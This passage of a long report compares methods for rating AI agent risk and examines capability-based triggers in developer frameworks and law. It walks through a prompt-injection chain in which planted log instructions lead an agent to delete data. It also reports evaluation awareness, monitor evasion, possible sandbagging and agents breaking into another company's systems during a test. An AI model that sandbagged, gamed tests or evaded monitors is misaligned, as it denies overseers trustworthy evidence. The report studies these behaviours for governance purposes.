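|---|---|---|
| Firm running the agent | Its own permissions, backups and accidents | Other firms' agents |
| Model developer | Updates and how many customers use each model | Customers' backups and losses |
| Insurer | Claims from many firms | Uninsured losses and accidents nobody reports |
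| National financial regulator | Financial firms in its own country | Other industries and countries |

The developer is best placed to notice a faulty update but needs the firms' help to estimate the damage. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that records which model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent shares with others. They designed it for a single fleet, but a regulator could collect the same information from many firms. The regulator would then know, for example, how many agents on one model can delete production data and how many receive updates on the same day.

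Someone with that information could still use a matrix if "all agents on this model fail together" had its own row. In the example, this happens once in ten years, which is exactly on SP 800-30's border between "very low" and "low" likelihood. With a "very high" impact, the risk would be low or moderate, depending on which side of the border the assessor chose.

The probability would still be a guess. Nagaraj and Lee note that an overseer may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none, and cannot tell from overall loss figures whether agents failed together because of a common fault, contagion or deference. So they recommend assuming a range of severe scenarios instead of relying on one estimate. A regulator could ask the 1,000 firms how they would operate for a week if every agent on the shared model had to stop, and check how many of them expect to call the same specialists.

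## Adding factors or numbers to the matrix

No single firm can rate the whole population of agents, but each firm and regulator must still decide how to treat the agents it is responsible for. If two ratings leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous, an obvious remedy is to add the missing information as extra inputs, extra factors or actual probabilities. Some regulators have instead excluded agents from their schemes.

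### Regulators that exclude agents

The strictest exclusion is in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft EU rule on the manufacture of medicines. *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models fall outside the annex, and manufacturers should not use them in critical applications. In less critical work, a qualified person must make sure the outputs are suitable.

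An image checker like the one for Drug B's vials could meet these conditions. An operations agent that maintained the manufacturer's batch records could not, however good its backups were. A reason for the distinction is that passing a test is weaker evidence about the next run if the same input can lead to a different action. But the rule removes any incentive to make such an agent safer, because no safeguard would bring it into scope.

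The exclusion may not last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found some support for allowing generative AI when it consulted on the draft in 2025. It scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and was still considering what to change.

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models. The new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit score much better than an agent that makes payments.

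The draft annex discourages banks from using agents, but the guidance does not. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote that leaves the choice of controls for systems outside the guidance's scope to a bank's own risk management. A bank therefore had no federal guidance of this kind for an agent that could lend money, although it did for a model that estimates whether a customer will repay.

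That changed in part on 4 November with the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin introducing a framework for its bank examiners. The OCC suggests classifying AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

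Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors a bank could consider, including reversibility, the scope of permissions and dependence on other systems. Banks may also monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm, not only average performance. None of this is binding, and the OCC does not require banks to add up the risks of their separate AI systems.

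The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed. The FCA expects firms to be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create and which controls they need, both in real time and under stress. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent. A firm could use a matrix to prepare for these expectations, but a single rating for ordinary conditions would not cover stress.

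### Agent-specific inputs for likelihood and impact

Singapore's framework makes the smallest change to the usual method. IMDA still treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, but lists the agent features that should raise each rating. Version 1.5, from May 2026, added system complexity and the use of outside suppliers to the list. The right-hand column below applies these factors to the operations agent.

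| Rating | What raises it | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little tolerance for error, or many critical processes that depend on the agent | High: customers and staff rely on the database |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data, especially with a memory that lasts between sessions | High: it can read customer records |
| Impact | Access to external systems, which it could disrupt or leak data to | Low: it works on internal systems |
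| Impact | A wide scope of actions, including changing data | High: it can change every server and table |
| Impact | Actions that are hard to reverse | High: it can delete the backups |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | High: it chooses its own steps |
| Likelihood | Complex tasks | High: it diagnoses unfamiliar faults |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems and untrusted data | Medium: outsiders' text can end up in its logs |
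| Likelihood | An outside supplier or operator | Medium: another company controls the model |
| Likelihood | A complex system, such as several interacting agents | Low: it works alone |

The impact is clearly high. The likelihood could be medium or high, because IMDA gives no weights or table for combining the factors and describes its lists as incomplete. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same agent differently.

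Even so, the lists fix many of the problems with model influence. The operations agent and the agent that can only restart one server both act alone, so they get the same rating on the FDA's first factor. They get different ratings on IMDA's factors, because the restart agent has a narrow scope and its actions are easy to reverse. The lists also lead assessors to ask whether the job needs an agent before they rate anything. IMDA notes that a fixed workflow works better for some uses, and an ordinary script might handle routine restarts.

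The main gap is frequency. "High autonomy" is a reason to expect more errors, but an overseer can't tell from it whether to expect one a month or one a century. The lists also omit the number of actions, so the operations agent would get the same likelihood at 50 actions a day as at 500. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA does warn that agents' speed and volume make harm hard to stop in time, and that errors can spread. For example, an invented inventory figure could lead later steps to order far too many goods.

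Access to external systems affects both ratings, since a connection can let data out and attackers in. This captures one way the two factors rise together, but an assessor who combines the ratings in an ordinary table would still understate the result. IMDA also counts an outside supplier as a risk, because a company can then see and control less of what the agent does. The rating does not account for how many other companies use the same model.

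### A register of scored risks

A single rating for the whole operations agent hides the difference between a needless restart and a lost database. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, scores each risk separately to avoid this. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the agency's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which starts from what a system can do, such as run code, search the internet or manage files. A central register lists the risks of each capability, along with those of the agent's components and overall design.

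Every entry in the register needs a source, a failure mode and a resulting hazard. For each risk that applies to its system, a team scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a threshold for each score, and if a risk reaches both, the team must adopt or adapt the controls that the register recommends for it.

One of the examples is an invented agent called Vibe Coder, which builds simple web applications for people who can't program. The register contains 48 risks that apply to it, including "overwriting or deleting database tables or files". Khoo and colleagues score the impact of this risk at 3, because a deletion would badly damage the system even though the agent only works in a test environment. They score the likelihood at 4, because other coding agents have done this. The company requires controls for any risk that scores at least 3 on both, so this risk needs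 them, as do 24 others.

For a production database, the impact score would presumably rise to 5. The likelihood score of 4 is harder to interpret. The top of the scale is "very likely", but the justification for the 4 describes such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". A manager who saw only the number might expect frequent deletions, but the operations agent is assumed to take one harmful action of any kind every eight years.

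The register connects risks to safeguards better than a single rating does. A second hypothetical agent, which researches topics on the web, has 38 applicable risks. After scoring, 10 remain, and the team has to address 17 controls. Developers can see these requirements before they start building, and an agent with fewer capabilities has fewer requirements.

However, the rule that a risk must reach both minimums works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the company lists "deleting the database and every backup" as a separate risk. Its impact is 5, but it is expected only once in 800 years, so its likelihood is surely 1. That is below the likelihood minimum, so the risk needs no controls. If the company uses the register's broader wording, the risk scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood and gets controls. Whether anyone protects the backups could depend on how finely the company divides its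 list.

The method also doesn't add risks together. It drops the research agent's other 28 risks one by one, without estimating their total. Khoo and colleagues do ask teams to assess the risk that remains after controls, and they warn that two or more capabilities can combine to create new dangers. But they leave each organisation to work out how large the remaining risk is.

### Tiers and scores with more factors

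Another approach rates autonomy, reversibility or the agent's tools as separate factors. The Singapore firm Dayos scored IT requests on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, and used the scores to create three tiers. IMDA reports that 60% of requests have low severity and are fully reversible, 30% have moderate severity and are partly reversible, and 10% have high severity and limited reversibility.

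Dayos rates tasks instead of the agent as a whole, so each tier leads directly to a decision, such as requiring an engineer's approval. But reversibility falls as severity rises in its tiers, so the published scheme does not show what adding reversibility changes. A tier for severe errors that are easy to reverse, for example, would show the difference.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, go further and propose a formula for rating agents at banks:

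R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst error, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool's weight is 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an external service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes.

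Agents that score at least 28.5 out of a possible 38 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Before release, a Tier 1 agent must pass tests with planted instructions and unusual tool inputs, and its testers must collect at least 500 samples of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 agent needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs.

The operations agent can overwrite critical data without confirmation, which corresponds to an impact of 10, and its autonomy is 5. Suppose it has four tools, for reading logs (0.5), restarting servers (2.5), changing settings (2.5) and deleting records beyond recovery (5). T is then 10.5, and the score is:

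R = 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 34.2

This puts the agent in Tier 1. With an impact of 3, the restart agent would score 10 and be in Tier 3, so this formula also separates two agents that model influence cannot distinguish.

The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the paper has 60 read-only tools, little autonomy and low impact. The formula gives it 9.2, whereas adding up its tools without a cap or weighting would give 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades. But the cap also means that the number of tools hardly affects the score even when more tools add risk. An agent that could read 60 confidential databases and query an outside service might leak all of them, and the score would reflect this only if the assessor remembered to raise I.

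### How the ratings respond to safeguards

Singapore's factors and the *Recursive Governance* score agree that the operations agent is near the top. They disagree about what would make it safer:

| Change to the operations agent | Singapore's factors | Score and tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | High impact, medium or high likelihood | 34.2, Tier 1 |
| One backup out of its reach | Lower impact | 33.2, Tier 1 (24.2, Tier 2, if the assessor also lowers I to 7) |
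| A person reads its logs every day | No change | 22.2, Tier 2 |
| A person approves every action | Lower likelihood | 10.2, Tier 3 |
| 500 actions a day instead of 50 | No change | 34.2, Tier 1 |

A separate backup would make the $50 million loss repairable, but by itself it takes only one point off the score. Reading the logs each day takes off 12 points, although the reader would learn of an irreversible deletion only after it had happened. IMDA's more cautious scale places an agent whose actions people only audit afterwards at the highest level of autonomy, so reading the logs daily does not change the agent's level.

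The formula's largest error is that it gives too much credit for human approval, which is also a weakness of model influence. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the score cannot exceed 14, whatever the agent's impact and tools. Even an agent that makes irreversible trades would be in Tier 3, with the lightest tests. Moving from no review to full approval cuts I × A by 80%, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Approval could lower the score further by also reducing I, because the paper's description of an impact of 10 assumes that no person confirms the action.

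The score does not include the number of actions either. Narayanan and Nagaraj address a different kind of sequence, in which one agent uses another's output. They draw a company's agents as a graph, with a line from each agent to those that use its output. If an agent fails a test, every agent downstream is blocked until someone resolves the failure, even agents that passed their own tests.

In a simulation of 17 invented agents, when the agent that executes trades failed, the rule blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The rule is written to block exactly those agents, so this result was guaranteed. The simulation used no language model, and the authors chose the scores and the graph, so it shows that the program follows its rules but not whether those rules prevent harm.

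The graph can contain a failure that passes from agent to agent within one company. It doesn't show that two agents share a model unless one also uses the other's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj cover this with a separate rule, under which a company suspends an agent when its underlying model changes and retests it before letting it resume. They allow no exceptions in Tiers 1 and 2. The rule would catch some faulty updates, but a company with all its agents on one model would have to stop all the important ones at once. It would also have nothing to run in the meantime unless the developer kept the old version available.

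### Probabilities along a causal chain

Probabilistic risk assessment differs most from the matrix. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace use it to trace how an accident could unfold and to estimate the probability of each step. The result is a detailed version of Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace paths from features of a system, such as its capabilities and access, to harms in society. They choose bands for likelihood and severity and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The result still contains bands, but readers can see how assessors chose them and challenge a particular step.

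The research organisation SaferAI uses numbers throughout. Its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack causes. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, which gives a range for the total harm instead of a single figure.

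The same reasoning works for the operations agent. The chain below follows an attacker who plants instructions in a log file, with invented estimates for each step:

| Step | Estimate | Frequency of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions reach a file that the agent reads | Once a year | Once a year |
| The agent follows them | 5% | Once in 20 years |
| Its commands delete the database and every backup | 10% | Once in 200 years |
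| No check stops the commands in time | 25% | Once in 800 years |

At $50 million per catastrophe, the expected loss is $62,500 a year. This matches the rate assumed earlier for the operations agent, if such attacks caused all of its catastrophes.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 25% is the chance that the checks fail during an attack, and that chance could be much higher than on an ordinary day. If the attacker's instructions also switch off the alarms, it might be 80%. The catastrophe would then happen once in 250 years, and the expected loss would be $200,000 a year. Conditional estimates account for factors that get worse together, as long as the assessor thinks about the attack and doesn't copy a figure from normal operation.

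The chain also ranks the safeguards sensibly, without a committee having to decide which tier approval deserves. A backup that the agent can't reach reduces the 10% in the third step to zero. A human approver who performs like Anthropic's testers reduces the final frequency by 13.6%, from once in 800 years to about once in 930.

For the 1,000 firms that share a model, a regulator could add another chain that starts with a faulty update and could harm all of them. The calculation must treat the update as one event. If each firm modelled its own update separately, the regulator could wrongly conclude that the failures would happen in different years, even if every firm's estimate was right.

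### More judgement and false precision

Singapore's factors require ten judgements for the operations agent. GovTech's register requires two scores for each applicable risk, so an agent with 48 such risks, like Vibe Coder, needs 96 scores. The *Recursive Governance* formula requires only an impact, a degree of autonomy and a class for each tool, but it relies on weights that the authors chose for their simulation. They note that a real organisation would have to calibrate the cap on T with its own data. A chain needs a probability for every step of every scenario.

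A score such as 34.2 looks more exact than the judgements behind it. If another assessor gave the operations agent an impact of 8 instead of 10, the score would be 28.2, just below the boundary of 28.5, and the agent would be in Tier 2. The formula also multiplies autonomy levels, even though they are only ranks.

Probabilities can mislead in the same way, but their uncertainty is easier to express. Suppose the overseer is 90% confident that each of the four estimates in the chain is correct to within a factor of three, and that the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, four such errors combine to a factor of about nine, so the catastrophe's rate could be anywhere from once in 90 years to once in 7,200 years. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true rate would be 81 times the combined estimate.

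A range this wide can still justify the $5,000 backup, since the expected loss is about $6,900 a year even if the event happens only once in 7,200 years. For more expensive safeguards, a more detailed chain would help only if there were evidence for its steps. Experts' estimates for similar models have included plain mistakes, as the study of ransomware attackers showed. The calculation also leaves out any scenario that nobody listed.

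A company with hundreds of agents could use Singapore's factors to find the ones with broad permissions and irreversible actions, then build chains only for the worst accidents those agents could cause. This would keep the number of estimates manageable, but the company would never build a chain for an agent that looked harmless in the first step. The table below compares how the methods handle the problems that the two-factor matrix has with agents.

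| Problem | Singapore's factors | GovTech's register | *Recursive Governance* | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence is "high" for every agent that acts alone | Mended by scope and reversibility | Mended by listing capabilities | Mended, but approval counts for too much | Mended |
| Harm builds up over many actions | Left | Left | Covers only errors passed between agents | Mended if the chain includes frequencies |
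| Combining ratings distorts the result | Left to the assessor | Left, with no total | Left, since it multiplies labels | Mended if the probabilities are conditional |
| Rare, extreme losses | Partly mended by reversibility | Can drop out below the likelihood minimum | Partly mended by rating the worst error | Mended for the scenarios on the list |
| Faults shared across companies | Left | Left | Partly mended by retesting after model changes | Mended only if someone models all the companies together |

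## Triggers based on what a model can do

Even a detailed rating depends on how one company uses its agent, which somebody has to foresee. The company also usually cannot see a fault that its agent shares with thousands of others. A *capability-based trigger* is instead a rule that imposes set duties once a model can do a specified thing, whatever anyone uses it for. For example, once a model can break into well-protected computers by itself, its developer might have to store it more securely, monitor its actions and limit who can use it.

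Other kinds of rule can look similar but depend on different facts:

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Who usually has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of use | The system's purpose and the harm a mistake could do | The company that provides or runs the system |
| Compute threshold | The number of calculations that went into training the model | The model's developer |
| Limit on permissions | A company's choice for a particular agent | The company that runs the agent |
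| Capability-based trigger | What the model can do in tests | The model's developer |

Suppose the company gave the operations agent's model a new job, summarising meeting minutes. A rating based on how the model is used would fall, and the company could withdraw nearly all the permissions. The compute threshold and the capability-based trigger would give the same results as before, because the model would be the same. Those two rules can also give different results from each other. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the small model may fall below a compute threshold but keep much of the large model's skill, which only a test would reveal.

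### One threshold from wording to release

AI developers wrote the first capability-based triggers for themselves. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2026, so that case shows how the whole process works.

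OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The path to that harm must be plausible, and the capability must be measurable. The danger must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

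- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition refers to a customer, a task or a decision. To check whether a model meets either condition, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. It can then order "deep dives", in which experts examine the model more closely. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools may draw out more later.

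A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet defined the safeguards for the Critical level, so the rule was to "halt further development" until it had. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

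In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Before it was sure, OpenAI began moving Astra into isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

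OpenAI took its most drastic step, stopping some of its training for two weeks, after agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model responsible was another unreleased one, not Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what changed during those two weeks, including a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

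On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently published flaws. On it, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

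The external evidence was more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a security company. Astra passed 86 of the 226 tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI therefore had to rely partly on judgement to decide whether Astra could defeat "many" hardened systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

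OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. It had trained the model to refuse more requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. For customers' agents that use tools, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an additional monitor for unauthorised actions. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The framework does not require approval from anyone outside the company.

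### What recent versions changed

These frameworks change often. In 2025, OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium" from its framework, which had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion, because it judged that the danger did not fit the definition of severe harm, and downgraded nuclear weapons to a topic for research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that September.

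Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally tied capability levels to the safeguards they would require. Version 3.4 (2026) is instead built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with external review. The company's notes on its AI safety levels, the core of the earlier versions, are now in an appendix.

This moves Anthropic away from a strict trigger and towards a written argument about overall risk. An argument can account for things a threshold leaves out, such as how people use the model. But it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken a promise.

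### Triggers in law

The EU and California both use the amount of computation used to train a model as a first filter. Engineers often estimate this as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of pieces of text the model learns from. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

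| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer |
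| Status | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

The EU AI Act's test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, after considering its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so this part of the law takes account of the number of deployments, which a single firm's rating leaves out.

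Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, a developer that signs the Code defines measurable *risk tiers*, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

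SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify any capability or forbid a release, but California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as not following its own framework.

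OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework has risk tiers for all four dangers in the Code, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. The Code thus influenced which dangers OpenAI measures, although OpenAI still chooses where each tier begins.

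### Why triggers suit agents

The first advantage is that nobody has to forecast how people will use the model. Nobody can list in advance the questions the operations agent will face, but a developer can test whether the underlying model can write a working attack. The developer still has to foresee the type of harm, because a test of hacking skill reveals little about whether an agent will confuse the only backup with an old one.

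A trigger also binds the developer, so one decision can cover every deployment. If 1,000 firms each rate their own operations agent, they may all choose different safeguards, and none can inspect how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's monitor covers every customer agent that uses Astra with tools, including those at firms that never rated their agents.

This advantage is weaker for models whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot add a monitor to copies on other people's computers, so a trigger has to take effect before the model is released.

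A safeguard shared by every deployment can fail in all of them at once. OpenAI warns that its monitor may interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's own apps, the user may be asked to review the action, but when a company connects to the model through its own software, the task stops. A faulty update to the monitor could therefore halt all 1,000 operations agents on the same night, some of them halfway through moving a database. Firms would need a way to finish or undo such a job without the agent.

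Finally, this kind of trigger can take effect before any accident happens. A clean record provides almost no information about a failure as rare as the operations agent's worst one. Astra's testers did not need to wait for a cyberattack on a power company, because laboratory tests showed that the model could build the necessary tools.

Testing an agent for a dangerous ability is not always safe, even in a laboratory, because the agent has to be allowed to act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had not designated their model Critical, since Astra was the first to get that label. Developers therefore need to limit an agent's permissions before they know how capable it is.

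### Abilities that outgrow the tests

A capability trigger depends on measuring what a model can do, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that this is becoming harder in METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

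At that rate, it grows roughly threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A model well below a threshold in January could have a successor above it by summer, so annual testing would be far too infrequent.

The tests also become more expensive. To find out how long a task takes people, researchers have to pay skilled people to do it. If five people each attempted 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 6,750 hours in total, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. By the time the results were ready, models might be able to do longer tasks.

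Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence behind a risk assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

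Supporters of triggers can reply that a developer doesn't need an exact measurement if it acts while still uncertain. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before confirming that it had. The safety margin in the EU's Code works similarly. If the same approach is applied to the time horizon, a developer that tests every six months and wants safeguards ready at 100 hours should start preparing at about 30 hours.

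This reply works while most models remain below the threshold. But OpenAI put both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. If every leading model has the same label, the label no longer distinguishes them, much as "high" influence fails to distinguish agents that act alone. The developer then has to add a new threshold or compare the models in some other way.

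### When models recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, which could undermine a trigger in two ways. The model might hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, so that the developer never applies the safeguards. Or it might behave well in tests of the safeguards, so that the developer wrongly considers them sufficient.

The second problem already affects the evidence on Astra. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of these runs. If Astra suspected a trap, it might have avoided cheating for that reason alone.

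Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, drew a similar conclusion. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo found that Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. OpenAI added a note to its system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". In some tests, it was also better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, but an overseer should not assume that the trend will reverse.

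The trigger itself is less affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Such a model can fail on purpose, but it cannot easily fake a new, working attack on a real browser, so a pass is still strong evidence. Astra crossed the threshold despite any incentive to appear weaker.

Failing a capability test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, because it may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect sandbagging should either find a method that overcomes it or assume the highest ability the model could plausibly have. But OpenAI admits that it would probably not catch Astra sandbagging covertly. A developer would then have to rely on other clues, such as much worse performance on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty.

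### An ordinary model with wide permissions

The operations agent could destroy the company's records with a password and one wrong command, which models could write years ago. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent police a false tip through an ordinary web form. No threshold for dangerous capabilities would have prevented either kind of mistake.

The gap is partly deliberate, because developers set their thresholds for much larger disasters. Even if all 1,000 firms lost their databases and backups together, at $50 million each, the total would be $50 billion, still below OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions". That would far exceed the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a particular kind of event, such as a cyberattack, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight or a model that evades control. A mistaken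 deletion by an agent with valid permissions does not clearly fit any of these.

A developer could add a threshold for ordinary agent work. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as a subject for research. But a threshold low enough to cover the operations agent would cover almost every current model. The developer would also have the same duties whether customers gave the model access to a database or a calendar.

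Supporters of triggers can accept all this and reply that triggers were never meant to replace limits on permissions. That is a fair defence, but it means a company cannot treat a developer's safety label as a rating of its own agent, because a model below every threshold may still be unsafe if it has the administrator password.

### Who can move the threshold?

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it was still planning the update. The people revising the framework therefore knew which model it would affect and how much a delay would cost.

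The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements in secret, but if several companies had such clauses, they could all lower their standards in small steps.

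Rewriting a framework doesn't always weaken it. OpenAI tightened several requirements after the Hugging Face break-in. A threshold from 2023 may also be useless for a model from 2026. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

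The law now makes some framework changes harder to hide. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The EU's Code requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office their updated frameworks. Neither rule prevents a company from raising a threshold. A legislature or regulator could set the thresholds itself, but it would update them more slowly, in a field where tenfold changes can happen within a year.

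### Likelihood and severity one level up

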